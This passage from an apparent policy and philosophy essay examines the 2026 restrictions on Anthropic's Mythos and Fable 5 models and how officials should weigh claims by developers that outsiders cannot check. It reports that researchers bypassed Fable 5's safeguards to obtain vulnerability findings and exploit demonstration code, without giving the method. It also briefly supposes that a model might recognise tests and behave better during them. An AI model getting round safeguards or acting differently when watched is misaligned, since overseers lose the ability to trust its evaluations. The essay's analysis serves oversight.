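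The government sorted people by nationality. It did not cite foreigners' lack of competence, and the directive's terms make it very unlikely that this was a hidden reason. The ban explicitly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped to build or test the models and would have understood them far better than most of the Americans it did not cover.

The directive may also have had other motives. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). RUSI treats the directive partly as a display of what Washington can do to an AI company. If that is right, foreigners lost access as a side effect of a domestic dispute, and what they knew about AI mattered even less.

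The ban had uneven effects. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the directive did not mention the older Mythos Preview and that some Glasswing members kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. ENISA had been invited to join Glasswing but had not yet received the model, and it learned that access was no longer possible. Techzine inferred that Anthropic was deciding each organisation's access in light of the export rules, using criteria it had not published.

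On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), which were more than 100 US companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved US organisations, while Anthropic continued to discuss its other domestic and foreign partners with the government.

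### The disputed bypass of Fable 5's safeguards

According to Anthropic's account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had reported the suspected flaw, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the report and issued its directive three days after the model's release.

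Checking whether the alarm was justified required the report, the software in question and Fable 5 as it was on 12 June. Anthropic, Amazon and the US government could presumably get all three. A foreign institute could not use Fable 5 during the suspension. When the model came back, it had an additional classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop this particular bypass. Anthropic said the classifier stopped it in over 99% of cases. Outsiders still could not use the version that had caused the alarm.

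Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration code. If so, the results in Amazon's report would not have given an attacker anything new. Other requests might still have got more out of Fable 5 through the bypass. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it was judging its own product while trying to get it back on sale.

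Outsiders could check the comparison without access to a restricted model. The weaker models were easier to obtain, and Kimi belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models. An institute would need the list of vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's post does not include. If Anthropic or Amazon gave that list to a few foreign institutes, those institutes could test this part of the reply within days, and an official would no longer have to choose between trusting Anthropic and trusting the US government.

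The two sides may have agreed on most of the facts. Anthropic said it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure lets through nothing dangerous. It considered the bypass a failure of this kind. The government could see the same event as someone defeating the safeguards of a very capable model within days. There was no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, as Anthropic pointed out, so there was no agreed point at which a government should act.

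Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon finding would score low on the first count if weaker models really could do the same. The scale seems sensible, though the companies drafting it will be rating their own models.

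The nearest thing to an independent verdict came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so its praise for the old safeguards would be awkward for the department. That makes the praise more credible, if Anthropic reported it accurately. But the official is reading a one-sentence summary by the company under test, in a post in which it also promises the US government earlier access to models, dedicated staff and computing power. The reported verdict also covers only how strong the safeguards were, not whether weaker models could do the same or whether the directive was reasonable.

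Lifting the controls doesn't settle the matter either, because the government may have accepted Anthropic's account, been satisfied with the new classifier, or struck a deal. It matters more for the loop that the people arguing were all insiders. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in June, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive. Nobody in this dispute is on record as saying that foreigners knew too little to have a view, but foreigners could not check either side's claims and were not involved in ending the dispute.

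### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA's case is the best chance to see what an excluded agency had to change before it was let in. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the agency to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the Parliament, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI, meanwhile, had offered the Commission access to a new model in a letter from George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led its side of the talks.

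Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA was expected to be the first EU body with access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency did not yet have access, although some headlines said it did.

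In the talks that followed, the EU had to arrange what Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* called "secure access" on the European side. According to heise online, the two sides also had to settle how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European bodies used the model. That question could have delayed access even if ENISA had employed excellent evaluators, since an agency has its own reasons to keep a foreign company out of its systems. The US directive then added to the delay.

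ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, and no report of the talks mentions that it had to hire evaluators or train its staff first. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. If ENISA had been too incompetent to be given a dangerous model, OpenAI should have noticed too. The comparison makes it less likely that Anthropic had doubts about the agency, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic had none, because OpenAI may have been less cautious or keen to look more helpful than a rival under pressure.

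ENISA's access is still partial, since it did not get Mythos 5.1. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and invited organisations to apply through its programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*). On 30 November it opened the model to US public-sector security teams that had passed its checks (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). The last public news of ENISA's access is from September, when it had Mythos 5.

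### Weighing the reasons

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason given | Kind of reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Hacking abilities could spread to people who would misuse them | Misuse | Anthropic |
| 2 June | US order provides for a government preview before anyone else's | Innovation and security, with a classified threshold | State interest; criterion unknown | RUSI |
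| 12 June | US directive bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security and a reported bypass | State interest and misuse | RUSI |
| June | ENISA loses its invitation while some members keep Mythos Preview | None published | Probably state interest, through the directive | Techzine |
| September | ENISA gets Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1 | None reported | Unknown | Business Standard |
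| November | Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its checks | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Misuse | NDTV Profit |

Nobody in the table gives outsiders' incompetence as a reason. This is fairly strong evidence against the loop, because the decision-makers had many chances to use that argument. For example, Anthropic could have given the European Parliament the convenient excuse that ENISA wasn't ready.

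Access also widened. About 50 organisations had a Mythos model in April, Anthropic was adding 150 more in June, and by November any organisation with a suitable project could apply. From 1 July the general public had Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. If outsiders' ignorance had been leading to more restrictions, one would expect the restrictions to tighten as the developers' lead grew. Instead, the tightest restriction, in June, ended after 18 days.

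Commercial interest is harder to assess, since companies rarely give it as a reason. RUSI suggests that a developer can profit from being a trusted partner of the US government, and that talk of danger may raise investors' expectations. Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 to develop other AI models also happened to hinder its competitors. But restricting Mythos presumably cost Anthropic sales, and commercial pressure has led it to loosen its terms at least once. Anthropic had kept prompts and answers from Mythos and Fable for 30 days to check for misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic now lets business customers keep this data on their own servers, because they disliked the policy and OpenAI had begun to offer terms without it.

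The widening did favour Americans. US organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 in June, and the US public sector got its own route to Mythos 5.2 in November. This may also give them an advantage in skill. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that one analyst at the American contractor Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the company said would once have taken a larger team several months. That is the company's own account, but people who work like this for months will probably learn things about the model that ENISA's staff can't learn by starting later on an older version. The gap in expertise could therefore keep growing even as access widens.

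### The argument that Europe lacked a technical counterpart

The best evidence for the loop is The Decoder's explanation that Europe had so little access in April because it had no body at Anthropic's technical level. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, so The Decoder did not think the cause was Anthropic's unwillingness to cooperate.

If Anthropic did reason like this, outsiders' lack of expertise helped to keep them out. AISI was among the first testers, which fits this explanation because AISI is good at evaluating models. But the explanation is a journalist's, and The Decoder quotes nobody at Anthropic giving it. There are also simpler explanations, such as Anthropic's 2023 promise of access to the British government. ENISA later got access without becoming anything like AISI, which suggests that Anthropic did not require a technically equal counterpart, even if having one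 might have sped up access.

Preferring experts is also different from penalising ignorance. A developer with limited time for outside testers might reasonably start with the institute most likely to find something. Countries without such an institute would then fall further behind, and an official in one of them might consider this just as bad as the loop. But this could happen without anyone arguing that her country should stay out because it doesn't understand AI, so showing that the argument is unfair would not prevent it.

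The loop would also require outsiders to defer to developers because they know too little themselves. In public, European officials instead lobbied for access and got some. When EU ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the view that it was a matter for other regions and not Europe, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary had proposed requiring independent evaluators to be present in the leading developers' laboratories. Civil servants may have given more deferential advice in private, but public sources would not show it.

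European critics complained mostly about who was deciding. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French AI developer Mistral, wrote that access had returned in the summer but that "the decision wasn’t taken in Europe, nor for Europeans", as quoted in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. Mensch has an interest in saying this because he sells an alternative to American models, but he is right about where the decision was made. The complaint would be just as valid if Europe had the best evaluators in the world, because it is about who has the right to decide.

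The Mythos case therefore supports only a weak form of the claim, in which a lack of experts may have given some countries lower priority for access. It does not support the stronger form, in which someone uses outsiders' ignorance to justify keeping them out or making them defer. The stronger form can't be ruled out completely while the threshold in the US order is classified and the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is unknown. The official can look further by asking whether previous work with restricted models counts in an applicant's favour in Anthropic's application programmes. If it does, the countries that Anthropic left out in April are now at a disadvantage as a result.

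## Deciding how far to believe developers whose claims cannot be checked

A developer that has run thousands of tests on a model nobody else may use knows more about it than others do, even if that is only because it kept them out. Similarly, if a surveyor bought the only road up a mountain and let nobody else use it, his figure for its height would still be the best one available. An official who stopped believing the developer because she found signs of a loop would only be less well informed about the danger to her hospitals.

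Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the developer is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions about its model, the official is right about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree 42% of the time, and the developer will be right in six of every seven disagreements. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the track-record argument. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) attributes it to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski.

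The weak point is the 90% figure, because the official needs some reason to think that the developer is that reliable and that it reports its findings honestly. If nobody else can check the developer's claims, nobody can catch it in a mistake or a lie, and it has less reason to double-check its own work. The loop therefore affects how far the official should believe the developer mainly by removing the evidence of whether it is trustworthy.

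### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

When experts disagree, a layperson can try to settle the question herself or work out which expert is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that most philosophers have thought the first approach hopeless because experts' training gives them a large advantage. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence for judging the experts instead: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, their interests and their track records. Hardwig had called trust in experts blind, and Goldman wanted to show that it need not be.

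Laypeople can't assess most of the premises in an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks they can learn something by watching a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. He warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Restricted access to models makes debates much less informative. A professor who suspects that a developer has exaggerated its model's hacking ability can't rerun the test, so the developer may seem to win only because its critic has no data. The official should count critics' silence in the developer's favour only if they had the means to reply.

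She can still look for mistakes that don't require AI expertise to spot. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) describes Thomas Grundmann's view that a layperson can reject an authority's claim because other authorities disagree, the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or the claim implies something false in another field. If a developer warned that its model could switch off ventilators across her country, hospital engineers could tell her whether the ventilators were connected to a network.

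The agreement of other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his word. Similarly, after a developer issues a warning, allied governments, newspapers and consultants may repeat it, and the official may feel that she has heard it from a dozen sources. Goldman says a second expert can add something by investigating the matter separately, as the UK's AISI did with Mythos Preview, or by going through the first expert's reasons, looking for objections he never considered, and agreeing only if those objections fail.

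Few people can investigate a restricted model independently, and those who can may share the same blind spots, because the developer gave them all the same version of the model and the same briefing. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often get their opinions from a common third party. The developer of a restricted model could easily be that third party. One institute's own tests can therefore be stronger evidence than the agreement of a dozen ministries that have only read the developer's announcement.

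Third-party appraisals include ratings, degrees and professional accreditation. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because people certify an expert when they believe she has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. He also cites Robyn Dawes's critique of mental health professionals, who had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. The people best placed to appraise a developer's testers are probably their colleagues, former colleagues or chosen partners, but outsiders can appraise the same testers' methods on open-weight models. An academic without access to the model may also know thoroughly what evidence exists and who disputes it, which Goldman counts as expertise in a weak sense. She could tell the official how good the developer's published evidence is, even if she doesn't know how dangerous the model is.

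An expert's interests are often the easiest of the five for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap may partly reflect which drugs the companies chose to study, but it would make most people read company-funded research more carefully. An official needs no access to know that a developer wants customers and investors. Finding out how far this has affected the developer's results is much harder, because there may be no independently funded tests of a restricted model to compare them with.

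Goldman is more concerned about biases that affect a whole field, because laypeople find these harder to notice. A field that excludes certain viewpoints may miss relevant evidence, and researchers whose field competes for funding may exaggerate its findings to outsiders. Both could happen in research on AI risk. If nearly all of a model's testers are American, for example, they may never try it on the software that runs hospitals in the official's country.

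Goldman says that track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can score some of an expert's past claims because they become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such questions right, especially questions with many possible answers, is unlikely to be just lucky.

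When a developer warns about a model and then restricts access to it, the warning is hard to score. If no hospital is attacked, the restriction may have worked or there may never have been any danger. Other claims can be checked later. Once software makers publish fixes, outsiders can examine some of the flaws that Project Glasswing's members reported. Anthropic's prediction that similar hacking abilities would soon spread can be checked against later models from other developers. The official should write such predictions down when the developer makes them, so that she doesn't remember only the successes. She should also keep separate scores for different subjects. Jäger ties authority to a particular domain and time, so a good record on hacking is little reason to trust a developer on biology.

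### When a developer's own tests certify its tests

A developer can also have a perfect track record because it scored itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an epistemically circular argument as one that defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

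In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) considers how anyone could show that their senses are reliable. To check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another person has to look out of the window or at a photograph. Suppose that 97% of a large sample of such beliefs turn out to be true, and we conclude that the senses are reliable. The argument isn't logically circular, since its conclusion doesn't appear among its premises, but nobody could establish those premises without trusting the senses.

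Jonathan Vogel's example, which the encyclopedia recounts, is closer to the official's problem. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right that time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. Because Roxanne never checks the tank itself, she would reach the same conclusion if the gauge were stuck on "full".

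A developer could do the same with a test for hacking ability. Suppose it announces that the test correctly classified all 20 of its models as dangerous or safe. If it decided which models were dangerous by running that same test, the score had to be 20 out of 20. The test may be excellent, but the score is no evidence of that. An official who reads that a test is very accurate should ask how the developer established the right answers.

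Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in such cases. Alston argued that circularity doesn't stop someone from being justified in trusting a source that really is reliable. He admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same defence, so a circular argument can't help anyone decide which sources to trust. Stewart Cohen worried that theories like Alston's make knowledge too easy. In his example, discussed in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, someone looks at a series of cards, judges that each has the colour it appears to have, and concludes that their colour vision is reliable. Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it would avoid this problem. But they would then need another source to check the first, and another to check that one, until they ran out of sources or went in a circle.

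The official doesn't need to solve this problem. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use that source. The senses may well be basic, but a developer's hacking test isn't, because someone else could study the same model with a different method. The test can look basic to outsiders, but only because they can't use the model.

Just as Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank, the official could have her engineers plant flaws in a piece of software, ask the developer to run its model on it, and see how many the model finds. The developer could cheat by having its staff search for the flaws, or by holding back results to make the model seem harmless. But the engineers would know which flaws they had planted without relying on the developer.

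Circular evidence can't resolve a specific doubt about a test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a reason to distrust a source undermines every belief that comes from it, so more beliefs from the same source can't restore trust. If the official suspects that a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, more tests of the same kind shouldn't reassure her. Rost writes that an AI system may also be part of the process that governs it, for example if a developer used a model to grade that model's own safety tests. Either problem could mislead even an honest developer.

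### How much one warning should change her mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how these problems affect belief. Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a new model is seriously dangerous. She assumes that the developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such models, the developer would warn about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 24 of the 80 others. So 18 of the 42 warnings would be true, and after hearing a warning she should put the probability at about 0.43.

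The table gives the results for other kinds of evidence. All the figures are invented.

| What the official hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Her new probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 90% | 30% | 0.43 |
| A second, independent warning | 90% | 30% | 0.69 |
| A second warning that only repeats the first | 100% | 100% | 0.43 |
| One warning from a developer that gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 0.27 |
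| Reassurance from the developer in the first row | 10% | 70% | 0.03 |
| Reassurance from a developer eager to sell | 50% | 95% | 0.12 |
| A warning from a developer eager to sell | 50% | 5% | 0.71 |

The second and third rows illustrate a proof by Goldman. The strength of two warnings together, from *X* and then *Y*, is the product of two ratios:

[P(*X* warns, if danger) ÷ P(*X* warns, if no danger)] × [P(*Y* warns, if *X* warns and danger) ÷ P(*Y* warns, if *X* warns and no danger)]

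The first ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. If *Y* tests the model independently and is as reliable as *X*, the second ratio is also 3. If *Y* always repeats *X*, the second ratio is 1 and the second warning adds nothing. A newspaper that reprints 80% of a developer's true warnings and 80% of its false ones also has a ratio of 1. A reviewer who endorses 90% of true warnings and 60% of false ones has a ratio of 1.5, so an endorsement would raise the probability from 0.43 to 0.53.

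Even a warning from the developer that gains from alarm raises the official's estimate slightly, from 0.2 to 0.27. If she suspects the warning is a publicity stunt, she should move back towards 0.2 but not below it, because the warning would be evidence of safety only if the developer warned more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones.

Reassurance from a developer that rarely gives it about dangerous models can lower the official's estimate to 0.03, while reassurance from one that is eager to sell can lower it only to 0.12. But a warning from the eager seller is the strongest single piece of evidence in the table, because that developer has so little reason to raise a false alarm. The official therefore has to ask whether a developer's interests favor each claim it makes, rather than apply one honesty score to all of them. The answer may be unclear if alarm attracts investors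 while reassurance attracts customers.

Restricted access leaves her unsure which row applies. Suppose she thinks the developer's rate of false alarms is equally likely to be 30% or 60%. She should then use the average, 45%, which gives a probability of 0.33. If outsiders could check the developer's earlier warnings, she might learn which rate was right and revise the probability to 0.43 (for 30%) or 0.27 (for 60%). The developer might also raise fewer false alarms if it expected outsiders to catch them.

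Her conclusion also depends on her starting estimate. A colleague who trusted the developer just as much but started at 0.05 would reach only 0.14 after one warning. Two officials can therefore trust a developer equally and still disagree about its model.

### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Under Bayes' theorem, the official weighs a developer's warning as evidence alongside whatever else she knows. Some philosophers think she should defer more than this to a real authority. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons. The track-record argument for this view is that if the authority is more reliable than the layperson, mixing in her own judgment will tend to make her less accurate.

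In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of this view. They argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically gains a reason to think the authority has evaluated the layperson's evidence better than she did. For example, an official might think a model is unremarkable after reading its published test scores. The developer has seen those scores and many unpublished ones. If the developer still thinks the model is dangerous, the official shouldn't count the published scores again as a reason for doubt.

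Others think an authority's judgment is a weighty reason, but only one of the reasons to consider. A layperson may know something the authority doesn't. Lange also describes Jennifer Lackey's objection that replacement can trap people in corrupt communities. Someone who has set aside all her own reasons has little basis for noticing that she has trusted the wrong authority. Jäger mentions a doctor whose advice has always been sensible until she tells her patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating her as an authority, but he needs some judgment of his own to see this.

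Lange's rule is about deferring to AI systems, but it works equally well for the companies that build them. He would defer to a reliable authority by default, except when the question lies outside the field in which the authority has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person deciding whether to defer has evidence that the authority plausibly didn't consider.

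In practice the two views differ only where the official has relevant evidence of her own. She probably has none about how often a model succeeded in a developer's internal tests, so the developer's claim has nothing of hers to replace. But she may know that her country's hospitals run old software that the developer has never seen, and the developer's general warning gives her no reason to ignore that. She might mistake a hunch for new evidence, but she can guard against this by writing the evidence down and asking whether the developer considered it.

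For restricted models, officials seem better off treating the developer's judgment as one reason among others. Letting it replace their other reasons makes sense only if they already have good grounds to regard the developer as an authority, and restricted access has weakened most of the evidence that could provide those grounds. Lange adds that weighing an authority's judgment against other reasons helps people keep their own expertise. This wouldn't make officials' current beliefs more accurate, but without practice at weighing evidence, they may have nothing of their own to add next time.

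### Matching belief to what people can check

A developer's announcement usually contains several claims, and how far the official believes each one should depend mostly on who can check it.

| Who can check the claim | Example | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, now | Weaker models find the same software flaws | Check it first; if the developer withholds what a cheap and safe check needs, stay near the starting estimate |
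| An independent tester with access, who has done so | Mythos Preview is a significant advance on earlier models | Mostly believe it, allowing for the conditions of the test |
| Anyone, later | Other developers will soon have models with similar abilities | Believe it provisionally and set a date to score it |
| Only the developer | The model behaved safely throughout internal use | Adjust the starting estimate according to the developer's record and interests |
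| Nobody yet | The model will never help with a serious attack | Give the developer's confidence very little weight |

Claims about what a model can do are generally easier to check than claims about what it can't do. One working attack shows that the model can carry it out, but even a thousand failed attempts don't rule out that a better-prepared tester would have succeeded. The official should therefore be quicker to believe a demonstrated danger than a reassurance.

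How exact her estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose an urgent repair to hospital software would cost €10 million and prevent a loss of €100 million if the danger were real. The repair is worth paying for, on average, if the probability of danger is above 0.1. A single warning justifies the repair whether she puts the probability at 0.43 or, because she suspects self-interest, at 0.27, so she doesn't need to settle the argument about publicity stunts first. If the more candid developer in the example reassures her, the probability falls to 0.03 and she can skip the repair, but if the reassurance comes from the one eager to sell, the probability is still 0.12 and she should pay for it.

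## Deciding whether a self-made gap undermines the right to be deferred to

An official who believes a developer's warning still has to decide what to do about it. The developer or its home government might ask her to defer to their judgment on this too, because they understand the model and she doesn't. If she doesn't understand it because they kept it from her, she may well ask why her ignorance should entitle them to deference. There was little sign in the Mythos case of anyone making this argument for deference, so she mainly needs an answer in case someone makes it later.

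A developer doesn't need anyone's deference to withhold a model, because it owns the model and can, within the law, decline to share it for good reasons or bad ones. It needs deference only when it wants its judgment to settle matters that are someone else's to decide. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas distinguish this practical authority, which concerns what people do, from authority over what they believe.

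### Acceptance that the restriction produced

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, starts from the idea that a state that coerces people and tells them they would be wrong to resist owes them a justification beyond its greater strength. Sparta offered none to the Helots, whom it held in servitude. Its citizens openly regarded them as enemies, and at one time its officials renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. Williams calls this a form of internal warfare, in which Helots who revolted were simply trying to fight back.

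Most power is less blatant, and people often accept it. But coercion can also train people to accept coercion, so Williams endorses what he calls the critical theory principle. People's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power in question produced that acceptance. Someone could use the principle against a developer as follows:

1. If a power produces people's acceptance of it, their acceptance does nothing to justify that power.
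2. The developer's restriction kept outsiders from learning about its model.
3. Outsiders accept the developer's authority only because they haven't learned about the model.
4. Therefore, their acceptance does nothing to justify the developer's authority.

This removes only one possible basis for that authority. The developer could no longer cite the many governments that back its approach, but it could still cite the danger.

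The third premise is hard to establish. Williams thought the principle sound but admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. Some ministries would have deferred even with full access, because they have no staff to use it. Newey argues in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that Williams would ask whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. The official can ask whether she would still defer if she had been able to test the model, and people who have tested it can give her some evidence. If evaluators at the UK's AI Security Institute used the model and concluded that the restriction was sensible, her acceptance probably doesn't depend on her ignorance.

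A developer could also reply that it hasn't coerced anyone. Williams was writing about states and the people they claim a right to coerce, and neither Anthropic nor the US government claims that right over a foreign ministry. On his account, outsiders have no right to become members of a state, so a foreign official presumably has no right to join a company's list of testers. The principle would apply more clearly if the US threatened a country with sanctions for building its own model and told it that resisting would be wrong.

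Aytac (2021) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle is really an epistemic standard, which he thinks is in tension with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from politics itself. If he is right, the principle might extend to companies, since they can distort people's beliefs too. Hall (2015) defends Williams's wider theory in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* against critics who say it contains hidden moral claims. Neither dispute changes much for the official, who needs to know whether she would defer if she were better informed.

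### Relying on ignorance that one helped to create

Under Article 25 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state may not plead necessity to excuse breaking an international obligation if it contributed to the emergency. A state that did not contribute may plead necessity only if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community.

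The corresponding argument about AI would be:

1. Nobody may use an emergency they helped to create as an excuse for taking over other people's decisions.
2. Those who say that outsiders are too ignorant to decide about a dangerous model are appealing to an emergency of this kind.
3. By restricting access, they helped to create the ignorance.
4. Therefore, they may not use it as an excuse for deciding on outsiders' behalf.

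The rule doesn't literally apply here. The International Law Commission (2001), which drafted the articles, explains that they don't cover the responsibility of anyone other than states. Necessity is also an excuse for breaking an obligation, and a developer usually has no obligation to share its model. So the official would have to defend the first premise as a moral principle that the law only illustrates.

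Even lawyers find it hard to decide who contributed to an emergency. The commission's commentary on Article 25 requires the contribution to be substantial rather than incidental. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Hungary could not plead ecological necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because it had helped bring the situation about. But when foreign gas investors sued Argentina over its response to the 2001 economic crisis, two tribunals disagreed about whether the government's own policies had contributed enough to rule out the plea. The official has a similar problem, since her country's lack of expertise may be due to low salaries and a shortage of computers as well as the restriction.

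The rule would also be too broad if it barred leading developers from ever appealing to an emergency they had contributed to. They helped create the dangerous models as well as outsiders' ignorance of them, so they could not cite the danger of their own models as a reason for caution, which would be absurd.

The best reply to the argument is that blame for an emergency doesn't decide who should handle it. Suppose a ship's captain has always refused to teach anyone else to navigate. When a storm comes, the passengers can rightly be angry, but they should still let him steer. His refusal matters more once the ship is back in port. If he still won't teach anyone, he can't use the passengers' ignorance to justify his command on every later voyage. Similarly, under Article 27, a state must comply with its obligation again once the necessity has passed, and it may still owe compensation for the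 losses it caused.

### Treating outsiders as people who cannot know

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that people can suffer a wrong specifically as knowers. Her main example is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice, as when police officers disbelieve a man because he is black. A critic of the developers could argue:

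1. It wrongs people to give their word less weight than it deserves because of a prejudice about the group they belong to.
2. A developer does this if it dismisses objections because they come from outsiders.
3. Those who wrong people in this way lose some of their claim to those people's deference.
4. Therefore, a developer that dismisses objections in this way loses some of its claim to outsiders' deference.

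The developer can reply that it isn't prejudice to think that someone who has never used a model knows little about it. Fricker doesn't count honest mistakes about a speaker's credibility as testimonial injustice, and she treats an unfair distribution of information or education as a separate kind of problem. On Fricker's account, then, the developer doesn't wrong the official as a knower merely by refusing her access, even if the refusal is unfair.

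The argument works better for things the official does know, such as what software her country's hospitals run. If the developer's staff never ask her because they assume a small country has nothing to teach them, that is close to what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. Christopher Hookway has extended Fricker's idea to people whose questions others don't take seriously, such as a student whose teacher never treats her questions as contributions to the discussion. The official might ask a good question about a model without being able to answer it.

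Still, the third premise is doubtful. A doctor who patronises his patients may be right about the dose. Fricker's work gives the developer a strong reason to listen to outsiders, but it doesn't by itself settle who should decide once the developer has listened.

### Following whoever would decide better

The strongest case for deferring despite a self-made gap comes from Joseph Raz. His central problem in *The Problem of Authority* is how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates Raz's answer with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. Members want the club to run well, and will probably achieve this better by following the board than by each deciding what belongs in the marina. Once the board has weighed the reasons for and against slides, a member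 shouldn't weigh them again before obeying.

Applied to a restricted model, the argument runs:

1. An authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves, and if deciding for themselves isn't more important.
2. The official already has reasons to protect her hospitals, and she will protect them better by following the developer.
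3. Deciding for herself isn't more important in this case.
4. Therefore, the developer normally has legitimate authority over her in this matter.

The cause of her ignorance is not a premise of this argument. She has to protect hospitals today, just as the passengers have to get through the storm, and following someone less competent would not undo the restriction.

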